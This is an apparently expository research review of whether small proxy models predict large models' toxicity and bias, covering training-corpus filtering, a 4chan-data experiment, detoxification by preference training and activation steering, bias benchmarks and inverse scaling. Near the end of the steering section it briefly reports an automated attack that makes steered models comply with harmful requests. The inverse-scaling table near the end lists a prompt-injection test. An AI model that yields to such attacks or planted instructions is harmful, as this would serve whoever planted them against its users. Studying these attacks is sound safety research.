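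The second statement is plausible, though the C4 comparison alone doesn't establish it. Changing the corpus from MassiveText to C4 lowered toxicity by 7 points, both without a prompt and on non-toxic prompts. On the same measures, the scores of the six MassiveText models vary by 7 and 8 points across a 6,000-fold range of sizes, so changing the corpus made about as much difference as changing the size. The comparison with GPT-2 strengthens the case for data, because GPT-2 was 30 points more toxic than the C4 model without a prompt. However, OpenAI also designed and trained GPT-2 differently, so that gap isn't due to the corpus alone.

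C4 makes up 10% of MassiveText. Books make up another 27% and were among the sources with the highest toxicity scores, which may explain part of the difference. Computer code also scored high, but the researchers suspect this was only because the classifier was uncertain about unfamiliar text.

The toxicity results include C4 models only at 1.4B, so they show that the choice of corpus can matter at that size, but not whether the 7-point effect would grow, shrink or reverse at 280B. Comparing the 1.4B C4 model with the 280B MassiveText model can't settle this, because both size and corpus differ. They scored 37% and 38% on non-toxic prompts, which would make the corpora look almost equally toxic.

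The formula above suggests that the corpus effect could shrink as models grow. If two corpora differ only in m, the scores after the same prompt differ by (1 − k) × (m_B − m_A). As k rises with size, the corpus average matters less relative to the prompt. If m differs by 0.04, the corpus effect would be 0.028 in the small model above and 0.020 in the large one. But k may also depend on the corpus. A large model trained on many abusive arguments may continue one more fluently than a model trained on few, in which case the effect after toxic prompts would grow.

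The size of the effect matters here because the Gopher researchers found that C4 produced less capable models than MassiveWeb, the web pages they had collected for MassiveText.

### Detoxifying models of five sizes

Wang, Ping and colleagues did apply the same changes at several sizes, although only after the main training. In one condition, they fine-tuned each model on web documents that Perspective API had rated as non-toxic, the method that Gehman and colleagues had used on GPT-2. In another, each model wrote its own training text. The researchers prompted it with openings that tended to lead to harmless text, kept the half of its output with the lowest toxicity scores, and fine-tuned it on that. The self-generated set was only a third as large as the set of web documents. These are the toxicity probabilities on all prompts:

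| Model | No fine-tuning | Web documents | Self-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126M | 57% | 37% | 30% |
| 357M | 58% | 43% | 36% |
| 1.3B | 59% | 43% | 37% |
| 8.3B | 59% | 45% | 38% |
| 530B | 59% | 49% | 43% |

The three options ranked in the same order at every size. The gap between the two kinds of fine-tuning text stayed at 6 or 7 points from 126M to 530B parameters. A developer choosing between them could have relied on the smallest model's scores.

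The benefit of fine-tuning over no fine-tuning varied much more with model size. Fine-tuning on the web documents lowered toxicity by 20 points at 126M parameters, 16 at 1.3B and 10 at 530B. Someone using the 1.3B model as a proxy would have picked the right option but overestimated its benefit at 530B by more than half.

Larger models seem to need more detoxifying data. Doubling the self-generated text lowered the 530B model's toxicity probability from 43% to 41%. Training on the original text five times instead of three lowered it to 39%, but average accuracy on nine ordinary tests fell to 58.8%, below the untreated 8.3B model's 60.0%. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), a paper on a different method called self-reflective detoxification, similarly reports that larger training sets reduced toxicity more, especially in larger models.

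These results are encouraging about rankings, but they come from briefly fine-tuning finished models rather than varying the corpus used for the main training. The self-generated text also differed between sizes because each model wrote its own. The web documents give a cleaner comparison, and only their effect halved.

### Errors in the toxicity score

All four groups scored their texts with Perspective API, whose operators regularly update its models. Wang, Ping and colleagues warn that scores may change over time and note that theirs date from before May 2022. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Pozzobon and colleagues on how these updates make comparisons between studies inaccurate, and they advise researchers to rescore old texts instead of copying published results.

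An update that raises every score by a similar amount changes the level but largely preserves the corpus effect, provided that the developer scores both corpora's models with the same version. If the developer scores the small models before an update and the large ones after it, the change in scores could look like an effect of size. An update can also affect corpora unequally. If a new version stops overrating text that mentions minorities, scores will fall more for the corpus with more such text, and the ranking may change even though the models are the same. A developer who keeps all the generated texts can rescore them together, or use another classifier if the service is no longer available.

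Toxicity classifiers don't all measure exactly the same thing. Jain and colleagues compared Perspective with Llama Guard, a Meta model that detects unsafe content, and found a correlation of 0.78. An angry diary entry full of swearing scored 0.93 on Perspective and 0.01 on Llama Guard, while an advertisement for marijuana seeds scored 0.08 on Perspective and 0.93 on Llama Guard. A corpus of heated but harmless forum posts could therefore rank badly on Perspective and well on Llama Guard.

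Human ratings partly support Perspective's scores. Wang, Ping and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate texts that 19 models and detoxification methods produced from 300 prompts, and the average human and Perspective scores correlated at 0.97. The classifier can therefore separate models that differ widely, but models trained on two plausible corpora may differ by only a few points. The raters also saw only the continuation that Perspective had scored highest for each prompt, so the check could easily miss abuse that the classifier doesn't recognize. This matters for the detoxification results because the researchers used Perspective both to choose the training text and to measure the outcome.

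**Sampling error.** Even a perfect classifier gives a slightly different score on a different set of prompts. Suppose that a model writes something toxic for 44% of 3,000 prompts. The standard error is

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 3,000) = 0.009

or 0.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 42.2% to 45.8%. If two models with similar scores answer separate sets of 3,000 prompts, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and a developer needs a gap of 2.5 points to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Giving both models the same prompts helps, as it did with the gender pairs. If the models disagree on 25% of the prompts, the threshold falls to about 1.8 points. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 9,600 prompts.

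On the same assumption, the threshold for the 5,000 Pythia prompts is 1.4 points. The 11-point rise from 70M to 1B is far above that, but the scores from 1B to 12B span 1.2 points, so sampling error could account for all the differences among them. Gopher's 7-point corpus effect on non-toxic prompts is too large to be sampling error, since even with 3,000 prompts it would be more than five standard errors.

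These calculations leave out variation between training seeds. If toxicity probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points (an illustrative figure), the threshold for comparing two single runs would be about 5.8 points with 3,000 prompts and 5.5 with an unlimited number. The 7-point effect of C4 would still exceed these thresholds, but the 4-point effect on toxic prompts would not.

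A researcher could use the ten-seed Pythia models to replace that illustrative figure with a measured one at sizes up to 410M parameters. This would only require generating and scoring text from the 50 existing models, a total of 3.75 million short texts with 3,000 prompts per model and 25 continuations per prompt.

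## Toxic text in the training data of 1B models, before and after post-training

The two corpora in the Gopher comparison differed in topics and style as well as toxicity, so the 7-point gap between their models doesn't show what toxic text does by itself. Two groups have tested this more directly in models of 1B to 1.5B parameters by adding or removing toxic text and changing as little else as possible. One removed toxic web pages, which made the models less toxic but worse at recognizing toxicity. The other added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions. The posts made the base model more toxic, but after preference training it was less toxic than a model trained without them.

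### Removing toxic pages

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5B parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document with Perspective API and removed those above one of five thresholds. The highest, 0.95, removed only the most toxic documents, and the lowest, 0.3, removed about 40% of the text. They also tried a word list, which removed any page containing a listed obscenity, and an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of C4.

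They then measured each base model's toxicity probability, again with 25 continuations per prompt. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model to detect offensive or hateful text and averaged the percentage change across four tests. These are the results, with toxicity measured on non-toxic prompts:

| Filter | C4: text kept | C4: toxicity | C4: recognition | Pile: text kept | Pile: toxicity | Pile: recognition |
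|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92.2% | 49.6% | +1.4 | – | – | – |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 0 | 100% | 44.4% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 41.9% | −0.7 | 99.1% | 43.9% | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | −0.9 | 97.4% | 41.9% | −0.9 |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | −1.6 | 90.8% | 39.9% | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | −1.8 | 80.7% | 35.0% | −1.6 |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | −5.2 | 60.1% | 31.4% | −2.7 |
| Word list | 78.6% | 31.8% | −1.8 | 70.7% | 33.6% | −1.6 |

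On C4, the strictest filter more than halved toxicity and lowered recognition by 5.2%. Most of that loss came from two rounds of DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be hard to classify. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the later round, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. Average scores on ordinary question-answering tests also fell by 2.7%, though Longpre and colleagues note that training on less text may explain this.

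By contrast, filtering for quality with a classifier that kept pages resembling Wikipedia and books raised C4's toxicity probability from 41.8% to between 44% and 46%, though it generally improved question answering. Books may be part of the reason, because they scored high on both quality and toxicity. A developer who filters only for capability could therefore make a base model more toxic without adding any toxic text.

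### What the researchers repeated at a second size

Longpre and colleagues also had a 20M model but didn't use it to test the toxicity filters, so their results don't show whether the filters would rank in the same order at 20M and 1.5B.

They did repeat their experiment on the age of the text with 20M models. They trained models on versions of C4 collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, fine-tuned them on five tasks, and measured how much the scores fell for each year between the training text and the test. Scores fell by an average of 0.41 points a year at 1.5B and 0.08 at 20M. On news summarization, they fell by 0.73 points a year in the large model but rose by 0.31 in the small one. The experiment measured task performance rather than safety, but a developer with only the 20M models would have concluded that the age of the text hardly mattered.

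The same seven toxicity-filter options (no filter, five thresholds and the word list) were tested on both C4 and the Pile, so their rankings can be compared across corpora. On non-toxic prompts, 19 of the 21 pairs of options rank in the same order on both corpora. On toxic prompts, only 15 do, with one tie. The word list moves from fourth place on C4 to first on the Pile. A filter's rank can therefore depend on the corpus even when the model size stays the same.

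Some of the disagreement may be chance, since Longpre and colleagues trained each model once. The unfiltered C4 model's score on one recognition test is 91.2 in one part of their paper and 93.1 in another. Its average over all four tests differs by only about 0.1 points between the two, so the large loss at the strictest threshold is probably real, but the losses of about 1% at the loosest thresholds are much less certain.

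More ordinary choices of training data had smaller effects. When the researchers removed one source at a time from the Pile, removing books lowered the toxicity probability by about 2 points and removing Wikipedia raised it by 4. Differences this small could be due to chance.

Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should choose a corpus primarily for how well it teaches the model to recognize toxic text, and use later methods to stop the model from writing it. They didn't post-train their models into assistants to test this.

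### Adding 4chan posts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested a version of that idea. They trained OLMo-1B, an open model design, on corpora in which 4chan posts made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the text and the rest was C4. They kept the amount of C4 fixed, so adding posts did not reduce the amount of clean text. The corpora ranged from 20.1B to 25.7B tokens, and the researchers trained two models on each, using different random seeds.

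They scored the models on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, again with Perspective API. The base models' ToxiGen scores rose with the share of 4chan text up to 20%. The researchers then tried several ways of reducing toxicity:

- A **prompt** asked the model for respectful and unbiased text.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** used general collections of instructions and answers.
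- **Preference training** used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, on a general collection called UltraFeedback.
- **Steering** changed the model's internal activations while it was writing and left its parameters alone.

The table compares the clean corpus with the 10% mixture. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text.

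| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
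| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The base model trained on the 10% mixture was more toxic than the one trained on the clean corpus, by 8 points on ToxiGen and 15 on RealToxicityPrompts. After preference training, it was less toxic than the clean model by 11 and 17 points, respectively. Much of the reversal occurred because preference training hardly changed the clean model, whose RealToxicityPrompts score was slightly worse than after supervised fine-tuning.

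The results after supervised fine-tuning are much weaker evidence of a reversal. The 10% mixture beat the clean corpus by only 1.7 and 2.2 points on the two prompt sets, and with 3,000 prompts, sampling error alone could account for gaps of that size. All four mixtures from 5% to 20% beat the clean corpus on both sets, but they were all compared with the same clean-corpus model. If that model happened to be unusually toxic, all four mixtures would look better than they are.

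The best share of 4chan text wasn't the largest one. These are the scores after preference training:

| Share of 4chan text | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 29.34 | 15.97 |

If the base models' ToxiGen scores rose at every step, they correctly predict the order after preference training for only 2 of the 10 pairs of mixtures, a decision accuracy of 20%, which is well below chance.

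### The cost of steering

To steer a model, Li and colleagues first trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each probe classified text as toxic or harmless using only its head's activations. The researchers then picked 30 of the model's 384 heads and pushed their activations away from the toxic direction each time the model generated a token.

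Weak steering on the 10% mixture cut the ToxiGen score from 49.50 to 16.25 and raised the loss by only 0.03. Strong steering cut the score to 2.63 but seriously damaged the model. The loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the model gave the correct next token, on average, a bit more than half the probability it gave before.

A fair comparison uses settings with similar losses. On ToxiGen, the model trained on the 10% mixture does much better than the clean model. Weak steering gave it a lower score (16.25, at a loss of 2.65) than strong steering gave the clean model (19.82, at 2.88). On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappears. The 10% model scored 14.28 with medium steering, at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model scored 13.33 with strong steering, at 2.88.

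Li and colleagues also attacked the steered models with an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the model trained on the 10% mixture and 46% for the model trained on the clean corpus. The gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Why toxic text might help

The proposed explanation starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

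Entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1, so the value lies between 0 and 1. Suppose toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless concept. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units along the harmless concept's direction. With an entanglement of 0.3, they move only 3 units. If a model has learned toxicity from very few examples, the toxicity direction may overlap heavily with the directions of other concepts, and removing toxicity would disturb those concepts.

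The researchers tested the first part of this in a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions. For N concepts in M dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

which is 0.43 in this case. They made some concepts rarer than the rest and trained the model with ten seeds at each level of rarity. The rare concepts were more entangled than the others, and as their share of the data rose, their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8.

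For the real models, the researchers used 8,960 human-rated texts from ToxiGen to compare probes on the clean model and on the 25% mixture. Average accuracy across the heads was roughly 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher with 4chan text. The 25% mixture also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters more for steering. Among the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, the researchers counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the mixture.

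This supports the claim that toxic training text makes toxicity easier to separate inside the model, but it doesn't show that separability causes the reversal. The probes tested the 25% mixture, and toxicity detection kept improving as the share of toxic text rose. If separability were the whole explanation, the 25% mixture should have been the easiest to detoxify, but steering worked best at 10%. Less entanglement should also make steering raise the loss less, but at the medium and strong settings the loss rose about twice as much in the 10% mixture as in the clean model. This may be because the same setting produces a larger push in a model with a stronger toxicity direction.

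### Choosing a corpus from base-model scores

The reversal in Li and colleagues' results is between two stages of training, and every model had about 1B parameters. The experiment therefore can't show whether training on the 10% mixture would also make a large base model more toxic or a large assistant less toxic.

It still matters for proxies, because a developer who compared these corpora using 1B base models would have rejected the 10% mixture. If the developer planned to use the same preference training, that would have been the wrong choice even for a 1B assistant. Using a larger base model wouldn't fix the problem, since its score would also come from before post-training.

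The obvious remedy is to post-train the proxies too, which takes little compute. With 100,000 example conversations and 60,000 preference pairs, at an assumed 500 tokens per answer, post-training would process about 110M tokens, or roughly 0.5% of the 20B or more that these base models trained on. The proxies need the same post-training recipe as the one planned for the large model, because the gap between models trained on Li and colleagues' different corpora was 11 to 17 points after preference training but about 2 after supervised fine-tuning.

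Measuring safety partway through post-training can also mislead. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued training copies of one partly trained 1B model on different 500M-token texts, then gave every version identical post-training, with three seeds. After supervised fine-tuning, the versions trained last on web text and on safety-related text were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web version and 24.0 points in the safety version. The 8.2-point difference had a standard deviation of 0.9 across seeds.

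Li and colleagues found that just asking the base models for respectful text reversed the order of the two corpora on both sets of prompts. This suggests an even easier check. If such a request changes the ranking, the plain base-model score is probably a poor guide to the assistant. But Touvron and colleagues found that a similar request lowered toxicity in three LLaMA models and raised it in the largest, so the check may not carry over to other sizes.

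### Objections to the 4chan experiment

4chan is an extreme source. Developers usually have to decide about web pages with some swearing or hostility, which could have quite different effects. 4chan posts are also short, informal and conversational, and some of the benefit might come from conversational text in general, which could make a model easier to turn into an assistant. Li and colleagues had no control run with 10% of its text from a politer forum. Such a run would separate the effect of toxicity from that of conversational style.

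The models trained briefly, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a fifth of the ratio in *DataDecide*. The 10% mixture contained about 2.2B tokens of 4chan, while a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain 10B toxic tokens if only 0.1% of it were toxic. Large models may therefore already get enough toxic text after strict filtering if the total amount is what matters, but they may not if the share matters. The experiment varied the amount and the share together, so it can't show which one matters.

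It is hard to estimate how much the scores vary between runs from only two seeds per mixture. Seed variation is unlikely to explain the large gaps after preference training, but the exact best share of toxic text is uncertain. All the toxicity scores also come from a single classifier, which has the weaknesses already described.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with larger models. The toy model gives one reason to expect a weaker effect in them. With 12 concepts, the lower limit on entanglement falls from 0.43 in 4 dimensions to 0.21 in 8 and zero in 12, so a larger model, which has more dimensions, might separate toxicity well without extra examples. But larger models also learn more concepts, and nobody knows whether the number of dimensions or the number of concepts grows faster.

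The closest evidence on the effect of model size comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). It removed medical text from the training data of models with 61M to 1.8B parameters, then trained probes on the models to tell medical from non-medical words. Among small models, the probes did worse on those trained on filtered data than on those trained on unfiltered data, but the gap closed as the models grew. If toxicity behaved the same way, the advantage of the 4chan mixtures would shrink with size.

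Toxic text may not behave the same way as medical text. When Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8B models to refuse medical questions, the model whose training data had individual medical words removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford argue that a model can easily tell a subject it has learned from one it hasn't, whereas toxic text consists mostly of familiar words in a hostile context. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who filtered biology text from the training data of 6.9B models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), similarly suspect that bad data can help with general tendencies such as toxicity, but that filtering works for precise knowledge. They also note that Maini and colleagues found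 filtered models sometimes easier to attack after safety training, which gives Li and colleagues some independent support.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) reduces toxicity by finding the words in a corpus that contribute most to toxic output and suppressing their influence during training. The resulting models were up to three times less toxic than models treated with methods such as DPO. A proxy with 7.5 times fewer parameters could identify the harmful text, which is encouraging for small models, but finding harmful text is a different task from predicting how two corpora will rank. This doesn't contradict the 4chan result, because Li and colleagues compared corpora under the same post-training, while *IF-GUIDE* compares ways of removing toxicity. A developer who wants a less toxic model therefore has alternatives to adding 4chan posts.

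A well-funded group could afford to test the reversal directly in larger models. Li and colleagues' runs each took at most 192 GPU-hours. A 7B model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters needs about 49 times as much computation, so training on the clean corpus and the 10% mixture, with two seeds each, would take about 38,000 GPU-hours at the same efficiency. That is less than 5% of what *DataDecide* used. Scoring the four models before and after preference training would show whether the reversal still occurs in models seven times the size.

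## Inverse scaling, question-answering tests of bias, and calibration

A classifier can score almost any text for toxicity, even muddled text, but a question-answering test requires the model to understand the question and reply in a form the tester can use. Models of about 1B parameters often fail at one or the other. Depending on how the tester counts those failures, such a model can look less biased than one several times its size.

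Scores on these tests can also change direction as models grow. Inverse scaling means that a score gets worse with model size, and some scores that did so recovered in still larger models. This makes a large model's score hard to forecast. There is much less evidence on the separate question of whether small models rank two corpora in the wrong order.

### Unusable answers

Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, tested four chat models on WinoBias, the pronoun test about occupations. They hid the pronoun in each sentence, as in "The secretary asked the mover when [MASK] is available", and asked the model to supply it in one word. Their prompts for one version of the test included two worked examples. These are the results on the sentences that require knowledge of the world:

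| Model | Male answer | Female answer | Unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.2% | 7.1% | 88.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 85.3% | 11.2% | 3.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 34.7% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 31.4% | 12.7% |

TinyLlama, the smallest model, ranks as by far the fairest when measured by the gap between male and female answers (3 points, compared with 74 for Phi-3.5-mini), but it gave very few relevant answers. Without the worked examples, 99.8% of its answers were unrelated, and the rest amounted to about two male answers and one female answer in some 1,600 sentences.

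The same thing happened on StereoSet, where the model chooses between a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated option. For race, TinyLlama's stereotype score on fill-in sentences was exactly 50, the ideal value, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 60. But TinyLlama picked a meaningful option over the unrelated one only 51% of the time, compared with 98% for Llama.

StereoSet has a combined score that penalizes this:

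Combined score = language score × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Here the language score is the percentage of meaningful choices and S is the stereotype score. TinyLlama gets a combined score of 51 and Llama gets 78, reversing their order. Kumar and colleagues rank TinyLlama as the most biased of the four models on every test, but that ranking is hardly better evidence about stereotypes. When S is 50, the combined score equals the language score, so in this case TinyLlama did worse only because it made fewer meaningful choices.

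On the gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs, only 3.2% of TinyLlama's answers were usable, and about four in five of those were stereotyped. Stereotyped answers made up 2.6% of all items, which would wrongly suggest a strong preference for anti-stereotypes if compared with the neutral mark of 50%.

The four models come from different developers, so their scores don't isolate the effect of size. In a data ablation, proxies may learn the answer format better from one corpus than from another, which can distort a comparison of their bias. Suppose 40% of one proxy's answers and 10% of another's are usable, and each proxy's usable answers split 60 to 40 in favor of men. The gap between male and female answers is then 8 points for the first proxy and 2 for the second, although the two are equally biased when they give a usable answer. Dividing by the number of usable answers fixes this but leaves few answers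 to compare. If 89% are unusable, the random error is about three times as large as with the full set.

A tester can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers, as Biderman and colleagues did with WinoBias. The small model then always gives an answer, though it may still be guessing.

### BBQ and the answer "unknown"

*BBQ* (Parrish et al., 2021) uses 58,492 questions generated from written templates to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information. A typical text mentions a man and a woman, and the question asks which of them is bad at math. The model can choose the man, the woman or an answer meaning "unknown". The ambiguous version of the text gives no clue, so "unknown" is correct. The other version adds a sentence that settles the question, sometimes in line with the stereotype and sometimes against it.

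The bias score runs from −100% to 100%. For questions with a clear answer, it is

Lean = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers except "unknown") − 1

For ambiguous questions, the tester multiplies the lean by the share of wrong answers:

Ambiguous bias score = (1 − accuracy) × lean

A model can therefore get a low score either by recognizing that it lacks information or by choosing at random between the two people. Here are three invented models on ambiguous questions:

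| Model | Answers "unknown" | Stereotyped share of other answers | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| Medium | 20% | 65% | 24% |
| Large | 90% | 80% | 6% |

The small model picks among the three options at random. The large model has the strongest stereotypes of the three models, but they seldom affect its answers. If these models were three sizes from one family, a developer who saw only the small and medium ones would expect the large one to be very biased.

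Manduru and Domeniconi (2025), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, call results like the small model's "vacuous neutrality". They tested nine post-trained models of 0.5B to about 4B parameters from four families. Bias scores stayed within roughly 15 points of zero, but the models' ability to answer the questions varied widely, and some of the smallest did little better than guessing. The 3B version of Llama 3.2 scored below 9% on ambiguous questions about age and nationality, but above 80% when the text gave the answer. These are F1 scores, which penalize both missed and mistaken answers.

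Such a model rarely answers "unknown" when a question is ambiguous, and its low bias score means only that its errors are split fairly evenly between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers. If it got every ambiguous question wrong, a score of 15% would mean that 57.5% of its answers were stereotyped. Manduru and Domeniconi recommend checking accuracy, the number of "unknown" answers and any tendency to choose a particular position in the list of options. A model that always chooses option A will also score near zero if the test shuffles the options.

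*EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues, 2025) used Spanish and Catalan versions of the test and found that models with high accuracy often relied more on stereotypes. Among the EuroLLM base models, the 1.7B version did better than the 9B version on ambiguous questions, perhaps because it was too poor at answering questions to show its biases. In the Qwen2.5 family, the larger models did better.

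Srivastava and colleagues published an earlier and broader test, BIG-bench, in 2022. It is a collection of more than 200 tests. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger models in that study showed more bias about gender, religion, race and nationality when the context was ambiguous. A typical ambiguous item compares the probabilities the model assigns to a boy or a girl being the one who "will grow up to be a good doctor". Like the fill-in sentences that Tal and colleagues used, it gives the model no clue to the answer.

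### Eleven tests on which larger models did worse

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, is the best-known early case of inverse scaling. Its 817 questions are meant to elicit common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Larger models answered correctly less often than smaller ones, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better.

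To find more cases, McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. Entrants submitted at least 300 test items and showed that larger versions of GPT-3 did worse on them. The organizers then ran the tests on other models, including unreleased ones from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants couldn't have tuned their items to. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. In each winning test, people agreed with the official answers to at least 98% of the items they checked, so errors in the answer key don't explain the large models' failures.

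McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- The model may **repeat memorized text** instead of following the prompt. When told to end a quotation with "heavy", it completes "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder".
- It may **imitate bad patterns** in its training text, such as common errors of logic. The researchers put TruthfulQA, social bias and toxicity in this group.
- It may do an **easier task that resembles the real one**, for example by ignoring the "not" in a question.
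- It may learn the **wrong lesson from the examples** in the prompt, even though those examples are correct.

The contest shows that inverse scaling exists but not how common it is, because the organizers selected for tests that exhibit it. They also awarded none of the larger prizes, partly because many entries didn't demonstrate serious real-world consequences.

### Larger models recover on some tests

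Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same 11 tests on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540B parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the original contest. Six tests were now U-shaped, meaning that scores fell and then rose with size. Four still showed inverse scaling, and one improved at every step. The figures are accuracy in percent, except in the last row:

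| Test | What the model should do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Negation QA | Answer a question with "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Change the end of a quotation | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
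| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence with its mistake | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the informative fact | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Redefine | Use a symbol's new meaning | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
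| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a simple equation | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Improving |
| Prompt Injection (loss, lower is better) | Ignore a planted instruction | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |

In Hindsight Neglect, the model reads ten examples of bets and then judges a new one. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The average result is

0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −$46.70

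so it is a bad bet. David takes it and happens to win $5, and the model has to say whether he made the right decision. In all ten examples, good bets won and bad bets lost. A model could therefore answer them correctly by looking only at the result, but that rule gives the wrong answer for David.

The 1B model scored 46.7% on 315 yes-or-no questions, within a few points of what guessing would produce. The 8B model answered four out of five questions wrong, apparently because it had learned to judge bets by their results. The 62B model scored 44.8%, and the 540B model judged most bets by their odds. A score of about 45% can therefore come from a model that has learned nothing about the task or from one that has partly learned to solve it.

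A small model's score can be very misleading, as the Modus Tollens task shows. The correct answer to every question is "Yes", so the 1B model scored 100% by always answering "Yes". It would have scored zero on a test where every correct answer was "No".

On four of the six U-shaped tests, the 540B model still did worse than the 1B model, and McKenzie and colleagues question whether some of these should count as U-shaped. The drop from 1B to 8B may reflect the amount of training data as well as model size, because the 1B model was trained on 40B tokens and the others on 780B.

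The shape of the curve also depends on the prompt. When the prompt included one worked example, none of the four remaining tests showed inverse scaling. When Wei and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the 540B model's accuracy on Negation QA rose from 40% to 89%. But the 1B model's accuracy on Resisting Correction fell from 92.6% to 0.8%, because it now had to write out its reasoning and a final answer, whereas before the tester had only compared two probabilities. This is the same problem TinyLlama had, but in a model that otherwise did well on the task.

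The newest model in McKenzie and colleagues' results is GPT-4, from 2023. It got every Hindsight Neglect question right and nearly every Modus Tollens question, but its accuracy on Memo Trap was below chance and below that of every GPT-3 model. These results are too old to describe the frontier models of 2026. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and doing so helped PaLM on most of these tests. They would probably do much better than the models in the table.

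### Where a 1B proxy sits on the curve

A typical proxy is too small to show most of these trends. On Hindsight Neglect, models fell below chance only at around 10²² training operations, and on Negation QA many families did so at about the same scale. The 1B models in *DataDecide* used 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A developer who ran either test on them would probably see scores near chance for every training corpus and learn nothing about the later fall or recovery.

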